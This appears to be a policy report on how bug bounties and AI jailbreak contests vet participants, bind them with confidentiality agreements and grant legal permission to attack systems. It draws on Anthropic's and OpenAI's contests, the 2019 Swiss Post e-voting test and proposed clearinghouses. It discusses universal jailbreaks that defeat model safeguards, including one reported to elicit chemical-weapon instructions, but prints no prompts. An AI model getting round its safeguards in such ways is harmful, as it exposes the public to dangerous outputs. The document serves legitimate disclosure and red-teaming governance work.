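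Organizers of contests on AI models have fewer established credentials by which to judge applicants. For its 2025 contest on GPT-5, OpenAI asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. It also invited people from a vetted list of trusted testers with experience in biology. A plan gives an unknown applicant with a good idea some chance against a well-known one. OpenAI did not say how people got onto the trusted list.

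Anthropic received 800 applications for its 2024 contest and invited 405 people, a far larger share than Synack accepts. Sharma and colleagues report that it chose them for the time they could commit, their experience of attacking models and their ethical judgement, and that the group included university professors, experienced contractors and "motivated newcomers". Only about 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Applicants' promises of time were evidently a poor guide to how much they would take part. Their statements about ethics may have been no more reliable, since most people can guess which answers an AI company wants.

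Skill tests also increase the danger from dishonest participants, because a more able participant can do more harm. In a contest on biological weapons, a trained biologist is a better tester than an amateur because she can tell whether a model's answer would work, but she could also make better use of that answer.

### Rules, levels of access and removal

Participants also agree to rules of conduct. HackerOne's researchers sign its rules of engagement before they start the identity check. Signing makes honest people less likely to mention a finding to a colleague without realising that this is forbidden, but it will not stop someone who has decided to leak.

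Organisers can also enforce rules by controlling the connection. Participants in Singapore's rewards programme must work through a private network gateway that HackerOne provides, and may lose access if they break the rules, according to GovTech's *New Vulnerability Rewards Programme to test resilience of Critical Government Systems* (2021). Synack has a similar gateway that records all of a researcher's traffic and lets the company halt testing immediately. Such a gateway captures what participants do to the system, but not whether they photograph the screen or talk about the work afterwards.

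Another precaution is to give participants only as much access as their work requires. Singapore does this in a small way. It pays a special reward for flaws with exceptional impact, but tells researchers which consequences qualify for each system only after they register. An attacker could use the list to learn what the government most fears.

The most elaborate example of tiered access is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. The program, expanded on 6 October 2026, lets security professionals use Anthropic's models with fewer of the usual blocks on hacking. It is not a contest, since participants use the models for their own work and do not compete for rewards, but the company still has to decide whom to trust with a dangerous capability.

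- **Defense Access** is for work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with government identification and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for authorised attacks on systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They have to provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and confirm that they carry out background checks.
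- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

The government therefore takes part only in decisions about the top tier. Existing members of Project Glasswing will move into that tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The broadcaster CNA reported that Glasswing had given access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for hacking, to organisations that secure critical software. A government may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out, but Anthropic does not describe what the government does in the review.

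In the upper two tiers, Anthropic vets the organisation and relies on it to vet its own staff. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. The limits on users discourage an approved firm from sharing access widely. The remaining risk is that someone at a legitimate firm is dishonest.

The final safeguard is removing participants. Synack says it monitors its researchers' online behaviour and removes people immediately when necessary. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who submits false documents, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Removal prevents further testing, but the person keeps what they have learned. Someone expelled from a chatbot contest may know a prompt that also works on the public version, and could keep using it from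 an ordinary account.

The main schemes differ as follows.

| Scheme | Who may enter | Who vets them | What they test or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synack's public-sector work** | Citizens of the Five Eyes countries who pass its screening | Synack | Government systems |
| **Singapore's rewards programme** | Researchers with Clear status and invited local researchers | HackerOne, at least for Clear status | Critical systems reachable from the internet |
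| **French military bounty**, 2019 | Members of the cyber operational reserve | The armed forces | The ministry's systems |
| **Anthropic's contest**, 2024 | 405 of 800 applicants | Anthropic | A safeguard not yet in use |
| **OpenAI's GPT-5 contest**, 2025 | Accepted applicants and people on a trusted list | OpenAI | A released model |
| **Anthropic's Specialized Access**, 2026 | Organisations authorised to test critical infrastructure | Anthropic and the US government | Models with fewer safeguards |

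Synack and HackerOne vet the participants in the contests they sell. They know the researchers better than a government department could, but they have a commercial reason to describe them as trustworthy. A system owner who relies on such a company should at least ask how often it has had to remove a researcher.

### How many people to admit

A larger group is more likely to find a given flaw. Suppose that each tester finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. One tester misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* testers miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

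1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each tester independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, a group of 20 has about a 33 per cent chance of finding it, and a group of 80 has about an 80 per cent chance.

The risk of a leak grows by the same formula, with *q* now the share of people who would leak. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants would leak, and that screening catches 8 of them but wrongly rejects 10 per cent (99) of the 990 honest applicants. Of the 893 people left, 2 would leak, or about 0.22 per cent. A group of 80 drawn from them still has about a 16 per cent chance of including a leaker.

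All of these numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The following table extends them to other group sizes.

| Testers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leaker without screening | Chance of a leaker after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 33% | 18% | 4% |
| **80** | 80% | 55% | 16% |
| **160** | 96% | 80% | 30% |

Screening is well worthwhile in this example, since 80 screened testers are slightly less likely to include a leaker than 20 unscreened ones. The size of the group still matters, however. Going from 20 screened testers to 80 raises the chance of finding the flaw by 47 percentage points and the chance of admitting a leaker by 12. Going from 80 to 160 raises the first by only 16 points and the second by 14. How many testers an owner should admit depends on how much worse a leak would be than a missed flaw.

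A leaker can also do more damage if participants share a discussion channel, because he may be able to give away everything. If participants see only their own findings, he can give away only those he made himself and the briefing.

The formula probably overstates a large group's chance of finding the flaw, because it assumes testers work independently. People with the same training tend to try the same things and miss the same things. Suppose the 80 testers fall into 20 groups of four whose members think exactly alike. Their chance of finding the flaw is then only 33 per cent, the same as for 20 independent testers, but the chance that they include a leaker is still about 16 per cent. An owner may therefore find more flaws by admitting people with varied backgrounds than by admitting more people.

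Inactive participants also add to the risk of a leak. Of the 405 people Anthropic invited, more than half never became active. They were unlikely to find a jailbreak, but any who had read the organisers' description of the system could have passed it on. At the illustrative rate used above, a group of 183 would have about a 34 per cent chance of including a leaker, and a group of 405 about a 60 per cent chance. An organiser can reduce this risk by inviting people in small batches and holding back technical details until they start work.

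Research on real bounties supports inviting a large group and including newcomers. Thomas Maillart and his co-authors studied public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017) and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, so an owner gains by attracting as many people as possible. Researchers gain by moving to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. This suggests that an owner who repeats a closed contest should bring in new people each time rather than rely on the previous winners. However, the study covered public programmes, where the owner has little to lose from a leak.

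Singapore's figures show that group size is only part of the explanation. By February 2023, GovTech reports, more than 400 researchers had taken part in the rewards programme for critical systems and had found 15 valid flaws, roughly one for every 27 researchers. More than 1,700 had taken part in seven rounds of a separate, invitation-only bounty and had found over 150, roughly one for every 11. The critical systems may have been better protected, and researchers may have worked harder in the second programme because its rounds lasted only two or three weeks.

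### Who gets left out

Strict admission rules can exclude people who would have found vulnerabilities. A Five Eyes citizenship requirement does not bind foreign attackers, and a self-taught hacker may try things that a certified professional would not. HackerOne makes no exceptions for researchers whose identity documents Veriff does not support, however good their record. Individuals cannot rise above the lowest tier of Anthropic's scheme unless they join or set up an organisation.

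Newcomers have also lost access to some open programmes. Node.js, widely used open-source software, set a minimum reputation score for reporting flaws through HackerOne after an increase in poor reports. Since February 2026, researchers with no score have had to contact the project's security staff on Slack instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

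Organisers reply that newcomers can still work their way up. Bugcrowd keeps its unpaid disclosure programmes open to people who have not verified their identity, so that they can build experience and credibility. GitHub (2026), which also set a reputation threshold, says that HackerOne allows researchers below it to submit up to four initial reports. This is a reasonable answer for beginners who can afford to work unpaid for a while, but it does not help people who are excluded by nationality or country of residence, however many good reports they submit.

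The organisers also argue that open entry now takes more work to manage. Lee says the surge in AI-assisted reports hit public programmes harder than private ones, although he gives no separate figures. The Pentagon's good experience with open entry in Hack U.S. dates from 2022, before that surge. Singapore's good experience also predates it. Its unpaid disclosure programme, open to any member of the public, had received over 1,000 reports by February 2023, more than 800 of them valid. Those figures show that unvetted people can be very useful, but an owner who opened a programme today would probably have to sort through more worthless reports.

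Excluding people does the most harm when the target is an internal system, because a rejected applicant cannot reach the network and the owner loses whatever that person would have found. Someone whom Bugcrowd turns away from a paid programme can often still test a public website and report flaws without payment. An applicant rejected from a contest on a released AI model can also still attack the product and may publish the result, so strict admission does little to keep the model's weaknesses secret.

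An owner can also reduce the need for vetting by giving participants less to leak. The copies the Pentagon built for the 2017 contest also served this purpose. Chris Lynch of Defense Digital Service told FedScoop that the copies let his office use researchers without security clearances, which had been hard to arrange. If the Pentagon had required clearances and used the real systems, it would have had far fewer people to choose from, and a single dishonest participant could have taken real data.

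## What participants must keep secret

Vetting lowers the chance that a contest admits someone who will leak, and a confidentiality agreement defines what counts as a leak. AI companies summarise these agreements on their recruitment pages. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to keep quiet about much more than unrepaired flaws.

### The agreement, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules of its standing contest on biological threats, sets out the more detailed terms. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, which is more than many private bounties allow. Without the company's permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, the names of other participants or any other information about the programme.

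The NDA for OpenAI's 2025 contest on GPT-5 covers communications as well as prompts and findings, so a participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a report cannot publish the correspondence for others to judge.

Neither company gives an end date for the duty of secrecy. Anthropic's ban covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. OpenAI says only that participants in the standing programme it opened in July 2026 will sign an NDA. The signed contracts could contain an end date that these summaries omit, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes both companies' NDAs as indefinite. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and has found universal jailbreaks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

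A participant must get Anthropic's "express consent" before telling an outsider about a jailbreak. Anthropic does not state how it decides or how quickly it will answer. Its list of permitted disclosures makes no exception for a government agency or another AI developer.

The clause on submitted data lets Anthropic use, store, share or publish everything a participant submits, indefinitely and "without further obligation" to the participant. This is closer to a permanent licence than to a transfer of ownership, but it favours Anthropic, which could publish a jailbreak the day after receiving it while the person who found it would still need permission to mention it. Anthropic has good reason to want wide rights, since it may need to train its classifiers on the prompts, but that training does not require participants to stay silent.

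Neither company's page specifies a penalty for breach. Under ordinary US contract law, a company could sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Damages are hard to calculate for a leaked jailbreak, and a court order comes too late once the prompt is online. For a researcher whose income depends on private invitations, losing access to the platform may be a more credible threat than a lawsuit.

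### How classified information differs

An NDA binds only the people who sign it. The company can waive it, but cannot waive the duty to protect classified information, which comes from the government. People with access to classified information sign a standard form, SF 312, which binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. They may pass the information only to someone authorised to receive it. If they breach the agreement, they can lose their clearance and any money they earn from the disclosure.

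Under the Espionage Act, participants who wilfully disclose national defence information to someone not entitled to it can be imprisoned for up to ten years, even if they haven't signed a secrecy agreement. Leaking an AI company's test questions is normally a civil matter, although stealing trade secrets is also a crime.

Researchers in the Pentagon's 2017 contest worked on copies, so they did not need clearances. But Executive Order 13526, which set the classification rules in 2009, lets officials classify vulnerabilities in systems related to national security. A researcher without a clearance could therefore find a flaw that the government then classifies. Public accounts of the contest do not explain how the department handled this possibility.

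The classification rules limit secrecy in two ways that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms do not. The order directs officials to set a date or event for declassification, and it forbids them to classify information to prevent embarrassment. Officials do not always comply, but critics can cite the rules when they don't.

### When US law overrides an NDA

Several narrow American laws limit what an NDA can do, but no single law frees a contest participant to report a dangerous flaw. The laws differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

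| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | Any individual | A possible breach of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| **Defend Trade Secrets Act**, 2016 | Any individual | A trade secret, to expose a suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
| **Federal contractor whistleblower laws** | Mainly employees of contractors and subcontractors | Abuses connected with a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials |
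| **California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act**, 2025 | Employees who assess or manage a developer's most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |

Laws that protect people who report a danger to the public mostly apply to employees, and bounty participants usually aren't employees. Laws that protect any individual require the person to suspect that a law was broken, and a jailbreak is not in itself illegal. A participant who finds a jailbreak and only thinks the government should know about it therefore has little protection.

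Participants can disclose more if the company has lied. California's act forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a company told the public that its safeguards worked while knowing of a universal jailbreak that defeated them, a participant could suspect a breach of the law and take the evidence to the state attorney general in confidence. If the company had told investors the same thing, the participant could go to the SEC.

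Even then, the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly removes liability only under trade-secret law. The company might still sue for breach of contract, although American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. None of these laws gives a participant a general right to go to a newspaper.

Disclosures of classified information follow a separate route. SF 312 states that it does not override the right to report to Congress or to an inspector general, and the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets a procedure for intelligence agency staff and contractors. Recipients must be authorized to receive the information.

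### The case for secrecy

Hardly anyone disputes that participants should keep an unfixed flaw secret. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed would let people extract dangerous information.

How long a repair takes is harder to determine. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google believes fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree with Google, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both views could be right about different jailbreaks. A fixed disclosure deadline suits a flaw that the company can repair in a week, but it could expose the public to one that needs a new model.

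Harmful outputs justify longer secrecy because they remain dangerous after a repair. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, still work after the company has blocked the prompt that produced them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let NDAs keep covering harmful outputs and full prompts, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level after a repair or a set period.

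The questions can also be hazardous. Good test questions cover the steps where an amateur would get stuck, so an amateur could learn from the list what to find out. Publishing them would also spoil the test, since applicants could prepare tricks that work only on those questions. But an organiser can keep the questions secret and still let a participant describe the technique that worked on them.

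Trade secret law gives the company a reason to require an NDA. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that showed outsiders an unreleased classifier without an NDA might weaken its case against a rival who copied it. Anthropic sometimes asks participants to test classifiers it hopes to launch later. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to restrict disclosure of a jailbreak of a released model, which any customer could find.

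A company can defend keeping even resolved jailbreaks secret. The fix may block only one wording, and an attacker who reads about the technique could find another. The old prompt may also still work on a competitor's model. These are good reasons to delay publication and leave out details, but they don't explain why a participant should still need permission to publish years later, after the company has withdrawn the model.

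### The case against

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later advised the Pentagon, objects to NDAs when payment is uncertain. In a post for her company, Luta Security, she complains that researchers can do the work, have a platform validate it and still earn nothing because someone else reported the same flaw first. She would also end NDAs for disclosure programmes that offer no payment.

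Her objection fits the AI contests well. OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first participant in its GPT-5 contest to find a true universal jailbreak, and could choose whether to pay for partial wins. All participants had to sign the NDA, including those who would earn nothing. A company could reply that participants knew the terms and that Anthropic, for one, gives them free access to a model. That is a fair answer to a hobbyist, but a weaker one to someone who spends weeks on a jailbreak and then can't sell or publish it.

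Moussouris also argues that companies use NDAs to isolate researchers from one another, according to TechTarget. Anthropic's ban on naming other participants could have that effect by making it harder for participants to compare how the company treated them. The ban also protects their privacy, which matters to people who work on biological weapons. An organiser could protect privacy and still allow these comparisons by letting participants identify themselves to each other.

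Critics also complain more broadly that companies use bounties to buy silence. The security writer Bruce Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* summarises an investigation by the magazine CSO, in which Moussouris and other experts called the practice a "perversion". The legal scholar Kendra Albert's talk *Everything Old Is New Again* describes how coordinated disclosure began as a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish flaws at once and companies that did not, and how bounty contracts have since let companies ask researchers to stay silent without agreeing to let them publish later.

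This secrecy gives a company less reason to repair flaws. The pseudonymous blogger binreaper (2026) compared five bounty platforms in *The Disclosure Gap* and argues that on most of them a researcher has no remedy if the owner leaves a flaw unfixed. Another blogger, mjg59, cites a flaw in the video-calling software Zoom that the company apparently did not intend to fix. If the finder had accepted Zoom's NDA, users would presumably never have heard of the flaw.

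Defenders of NDAs can argue that some companies would run no programme without them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The other vendors' policies excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations more often than any other AI problems they mentioned. A confidential contest is better than nothing if it leads to repairs. But this justifies NDAs for a company's first programme more than it justifies indefinite NDAs for a programme that already receives reports.

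NDAs also affect who applies. As mjg59 points out, some researchers value the reward most, while others would gain more from a conference talk that leads to a better job. A third group refuses on principle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest who worked in the area but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Nobody appears to have counted how many good researchers stay away because of NDAs.

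Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most serious charge is that current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than public safety. Their best evidence is that the terms cover flaws that have already been fixed and leave no clear way to warn other developers, though they cannot show what the companies intended. Anthropic, however, published a long study of its 2024 contest, including results unfavorable to the classifier. But a company that chooses when to publish can still leave out the contests that went badly, and participants who know about them cannot correct the record.

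They also overstate how few channels exist when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak on weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites anyone to email jailbreaks to its safety team. But the policy gives the sender no assurance, because its rules and its promise not to sue cover ordinary software flaws and exclude adversarial testing of models. Emailed reports can also go unanswered. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

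Anthropic's terms for other kinds of flaw strengthen the case against its contest NDA. In the May 2026 rules of its public bounty for software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) states that Anthropic aims to publish flaws it finds in other people's software after 90 days. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic relaxed Project Glasswing's confidentiality rules in May 2026 so that partners could share the vulnerabilities they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

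The comparison is limited because biological information can't be patched. The owner of a program can usually patch a flaw, and describing the old flaw then does little harm to people who install the patch. This difference justifies stricter rules for outputs and prompts, but not a rule that stops a participant from warning another developer about the same weakness.

### One jailbreak, three companies

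Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in a contest run by company A, under terms like Anthropic's. She suspects it will also work on models from companies B and C, so she tries it on them from ordinary accounts, and it works.

She may already have broken her agreement by testing the prompt on B's model. The test sent the prompt to B's servers, where B can read it, and A could argue that this disclosed a jailbreak outside the programme. She may also have broken B's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers forbid people to probe for harmful outputs.

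She can report everything to A, but she needs A's express consent to send the prompt to B and C. She might tell them only that their models have a serious weakness, but that would not be enough for them to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the legal position on such reports is ambiguous, so a cautious lawyer would probably tell her to wait for permission.

A can warn the other developers itself, because its terms let it share whatever the participant submits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But A has no duty to her to use the agreement. If C is outside the Forum, it may hear nothing, and its model would keep giving dangerous answers to anyone who finds the same prompt.

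Now suppose the NDA ends after 90 days, or sooner if all three companies repair the flaw, and includes the exceptions for governments and affected developers proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They do not give a number of days, so 90 is only an example. Under this NDA, the researcher could tell all three companies and a government agency on the first day.

| Recipient | Under terms like Anthropic's | With a time limit and exceptions |
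|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | Everything, at once | Everything, at once |
| **Companies B and C** | Nothing useful without A's consent | The technique, at once |
| **A government agency** | Only what a whistleblower law protects | The technique, at once |
| **The public, before repair** | That the programme exists and she is in it | The same |
| **The public, after repair or 90 days** | Still only that, unless A consents | A high-level account, without full prompts or harmful outputs |

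The second arrangement protects more users but creates more places where the jailbreak could leak. If each organisation independently had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo, telling A alone would carry a 5 per cent risk, and telling three companies and an agency would carry a risk of about 19 per cent. The extra risk has to be weighed against the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak while B and C are unaware of it.

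The 90-day deadline creates a risk if C has still done nothing by then, because even a vague public account may help attackers rediscover the technique and use it on C's customers. If C lets people download its model, it cannot fix the copies they already have. An independent body that could extend the deadline would help in such cases, as long as C could not get extensions merely by being slow.

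If the researcher had found the jailbreak before joining A's contest, she could have sent it to all three companies without asking A. Many NDAs exclude information that the signer already had, although Anthropic's summary mentions no such exclusion. A careful researcher might therefore report a jailbreak before applying, but she could lose the reward by doing so.

### The Swiss Post test of 2019

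The best-known case of researchers avoiding confidentiality terms and finding a serious flaw comes from Switzerland. In February 2019, Swiss Post published the source code of a new electronic voting system made with the Spanish company Scytl, as federal rules required. It also invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*. More than 3,000 took part.

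Anyone who wanted the code from the official source had to accept Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. It required researchers to report flaws confidentially. Before publishing, they had to receive an acknowledgement and then wait until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners, who could set a longer period. A new message from the owners would arguably have restarted the count.

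The agreement also barred people acting as employees, which would have excluded an academic working in her official capacity. It forbade actions intended to harm the owners' reputation. A researcher who broke the terms lost access automatically but was still bound by the duty of confidentiality.

Copies of the code soon appeared elsewhere, and on 22 February Scytl (2019) complained of unofficial repositories. Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society, Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne and Olivier Pereira of UCLouvain worked from a leaked copy and did not sign the agreement. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* explains that this let them publish without the risk of being silenced.

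The researchers published in March. The system was supposed to let observers check mathematically that nobody had altered the votes, a property called universal verifiability. They showed that someone could manipulate votes without leaving proof, as International Post Corporation's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) acknowledges. PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts* reports three critical flaws in all. Swiss Post stressed in a statement that the first error did not by itself let anyone break into the system, and that Scytl had already corrected it. An attacker would have needed access by another route, such as through a dishonest insider.

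One of the flaws also affected the older system already in use, so Swiss Post could not offer that system for the vote on 19 May, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. Scytl installed an emergency patch during an election in New South Wales, Australia. In June the Swiss government postponed plans to make electronic voting a regular option.

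The official attack produced much less. Swiss Post reported that hackers submitted 173 findings and the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest category. This does not prove that the confidentiality terms made the official test fail. Its participants mainly tried to break into a running system, while Lewis and her colleagues were unusually expert and studied the code, where cryptographic errors are easier to see.

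Accounts differ over whether the discovery was part of the official programme. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* describes it as part of the public test, and Swiss Post presented it as an early result of the test and of publishing the code. The researchers' account is better evidence of how they obtained the code. Swiss Post still paid a bounty, and Open Privacy received 2,500 francs of it.

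Under these terms, someone who reported a flaw on 7 February, the day the code came out, could not have published it before 24 March without the owners' agreement. By then the test was ending. The owners could have repaired the flaw quietly, but voters and the officials responsible for approving the system might not have learned of it until much later.

Swissinfo also reports that the error had come to light in 2017 but was not fully corrected. An owner that has already failed to fix a flaw is poorly placed to decide alone when the public can learn about it. The Swiss terms were mild compared with those of the AI contests, because they eventually allowed publication.

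Anyone could use the leaked copies, including attackers who would not report flaws to Swiss Post. But under the law, the public was already meant to be able to examine the code, so the leak revealed little that an attacker could not have obtained by registering. The same would not be true of a leaked set of biological questions. Swiss Post has since dropped the restrictive approach, and its *Community programme* now invites people to test, share and modify the code.

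### Ways to report without an indefinite NDA

Anthropic already runs a more open channel for one kind of jailbreak. When it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a government-ordered suspension, it opened an unpaid HackerOne programme for reporting techniques that defeat the model's safeguards against hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

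Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biological contest to outside pressure, since the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. The subject matter may also explain the difference. Security researchers have published software flaws for decades, and defenders can use what they publish. The channel also covers a released model and does not require Anthropic to hand out hazardous questions. Both explanations are plausible, but if the second is right, Anthropic probably could not simply copy the channel for biology.

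A biological channel could still copy part of that approach by accepting reports from anyone, letting the finder warn other developers and keeping the outputs secret. Not paying finders would be a weakness. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that without well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

The FLARE-AI tool is meant to reduce the work of reporting an AI flaw to several organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields and collected different information, so a researcher whose jailbreak worked on several models had to fill in a new form for each developer.

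FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. The researcher answers a few questions about the type of flaw, and the form then shows fields for the details recipients need, such as the model's version and how the researcher accessed it. The tool produces a standard report, which the researcher can download or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

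One of the recipients is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software companies since 1988. It can contact every affected company and set a common date for publication, so no single company controls the finding. But FLARE-AI does not release anyone from an NDA, so the researcher in the example above could not use it to warn B and C until A agreed. For dangerous biological material, she would also have to choose the recipients carefully, because some run public databases.

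Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check who the submitters are, grade their reports against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

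Such a body would remove the conflict of interest in letting a company decide whether the public hears about its own failures, but it would still have conflicts because it would depend on the developers' money and cooperation. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models at once, so it would attract thieves. It could reduce that danger by deleting each prompt once the flaw is fixed and keeping only a description.

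The US government has built something similar for software. On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that people find with AI (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). Participation is voluntary. The system checks incoming reports, removes duplicates, and then opens cases on the platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

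Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in an AI model's behaviour, so a universal jailbreak does not obviously belong there. Its reception is still a warning to anyone planning a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government had promised too much, although they thought the system could help organisations decide what to patch first. Even if a clearinghouse sends a report to the right company, that company still has to fix the flaw.

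## Legal permission and the test environment

A contest participant who breaks into the target does much the same thing as a criminal intruder, often with the same tools. The legal difference is that the owner has given permission. The organiser therefore has to write down exactly what that permission covers and choose a test environment where mistakes do little damage.

### How scope makes an intrusion lawful

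The main federal anti-hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. A contest's scope supplies that authorisation. If the scope lists only server A, a participant may break into server A but may not use a password she finds there to log in to server B.

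In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. A person exceeds authorised access by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them. On this reasoning, a participant who describes a flaw to a friend breaks the NDA but not the CFAA, while one who enters an excluded server may break both.

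The Justice Department revised its policy on charging CFAA cases on 19 May 2022. Some of the changes concern situations that *Van Buren* raised, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. The policy tells federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines by three conditions. The researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm to the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

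According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department also decided not to prosecute most cases where someone only exceeded a contractual limit. For example, using a pseudonym on a social network that prohibits them is not enough for a federal charge. Prosecutors concentrate on people who had no authorisation at all, and on those who were allowed to use part of a computer but knowingly entered a part that was off limits to them, such as other users' email. A written scope therefore protects participants who follow it, but it also makes it hard for anyone who goes beyond it to claim they didn't know the limits.

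The policy has large gaps. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil lawsuits under the CFAA, so a company can still sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that states have their own anti-hacking laws, some broader than the federal one. A later administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

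An owner's permission is much better protection than the Justice Department's policy, because lack of permission is what makes access unlawful. A participant who stays in scope should rarely need the policy. It matters more to someone who misreads an unclear scope or accidentally goes outside it, and a safe harbour also helps in those cases. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue researchers or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules.

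### Systems that belong to someone else

An owner can give permission only for systems it controls. Most organisations rent servers from a cloud company, buy software from suppliers and hold accounts for customers, and a test can affect any of these. If a participant follows a flaw from the owner's website into a supplier's database, the owner's safe harbour does not stop the supplier from suing.

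The organiser has to identify in the scope who owns each system, and either get consent from outside owners or exclude their systems. In the Pentagon's twelve-week routine, staff draft a technical scoping document before they choose a company to run the contest, according to Defense Digital Service.

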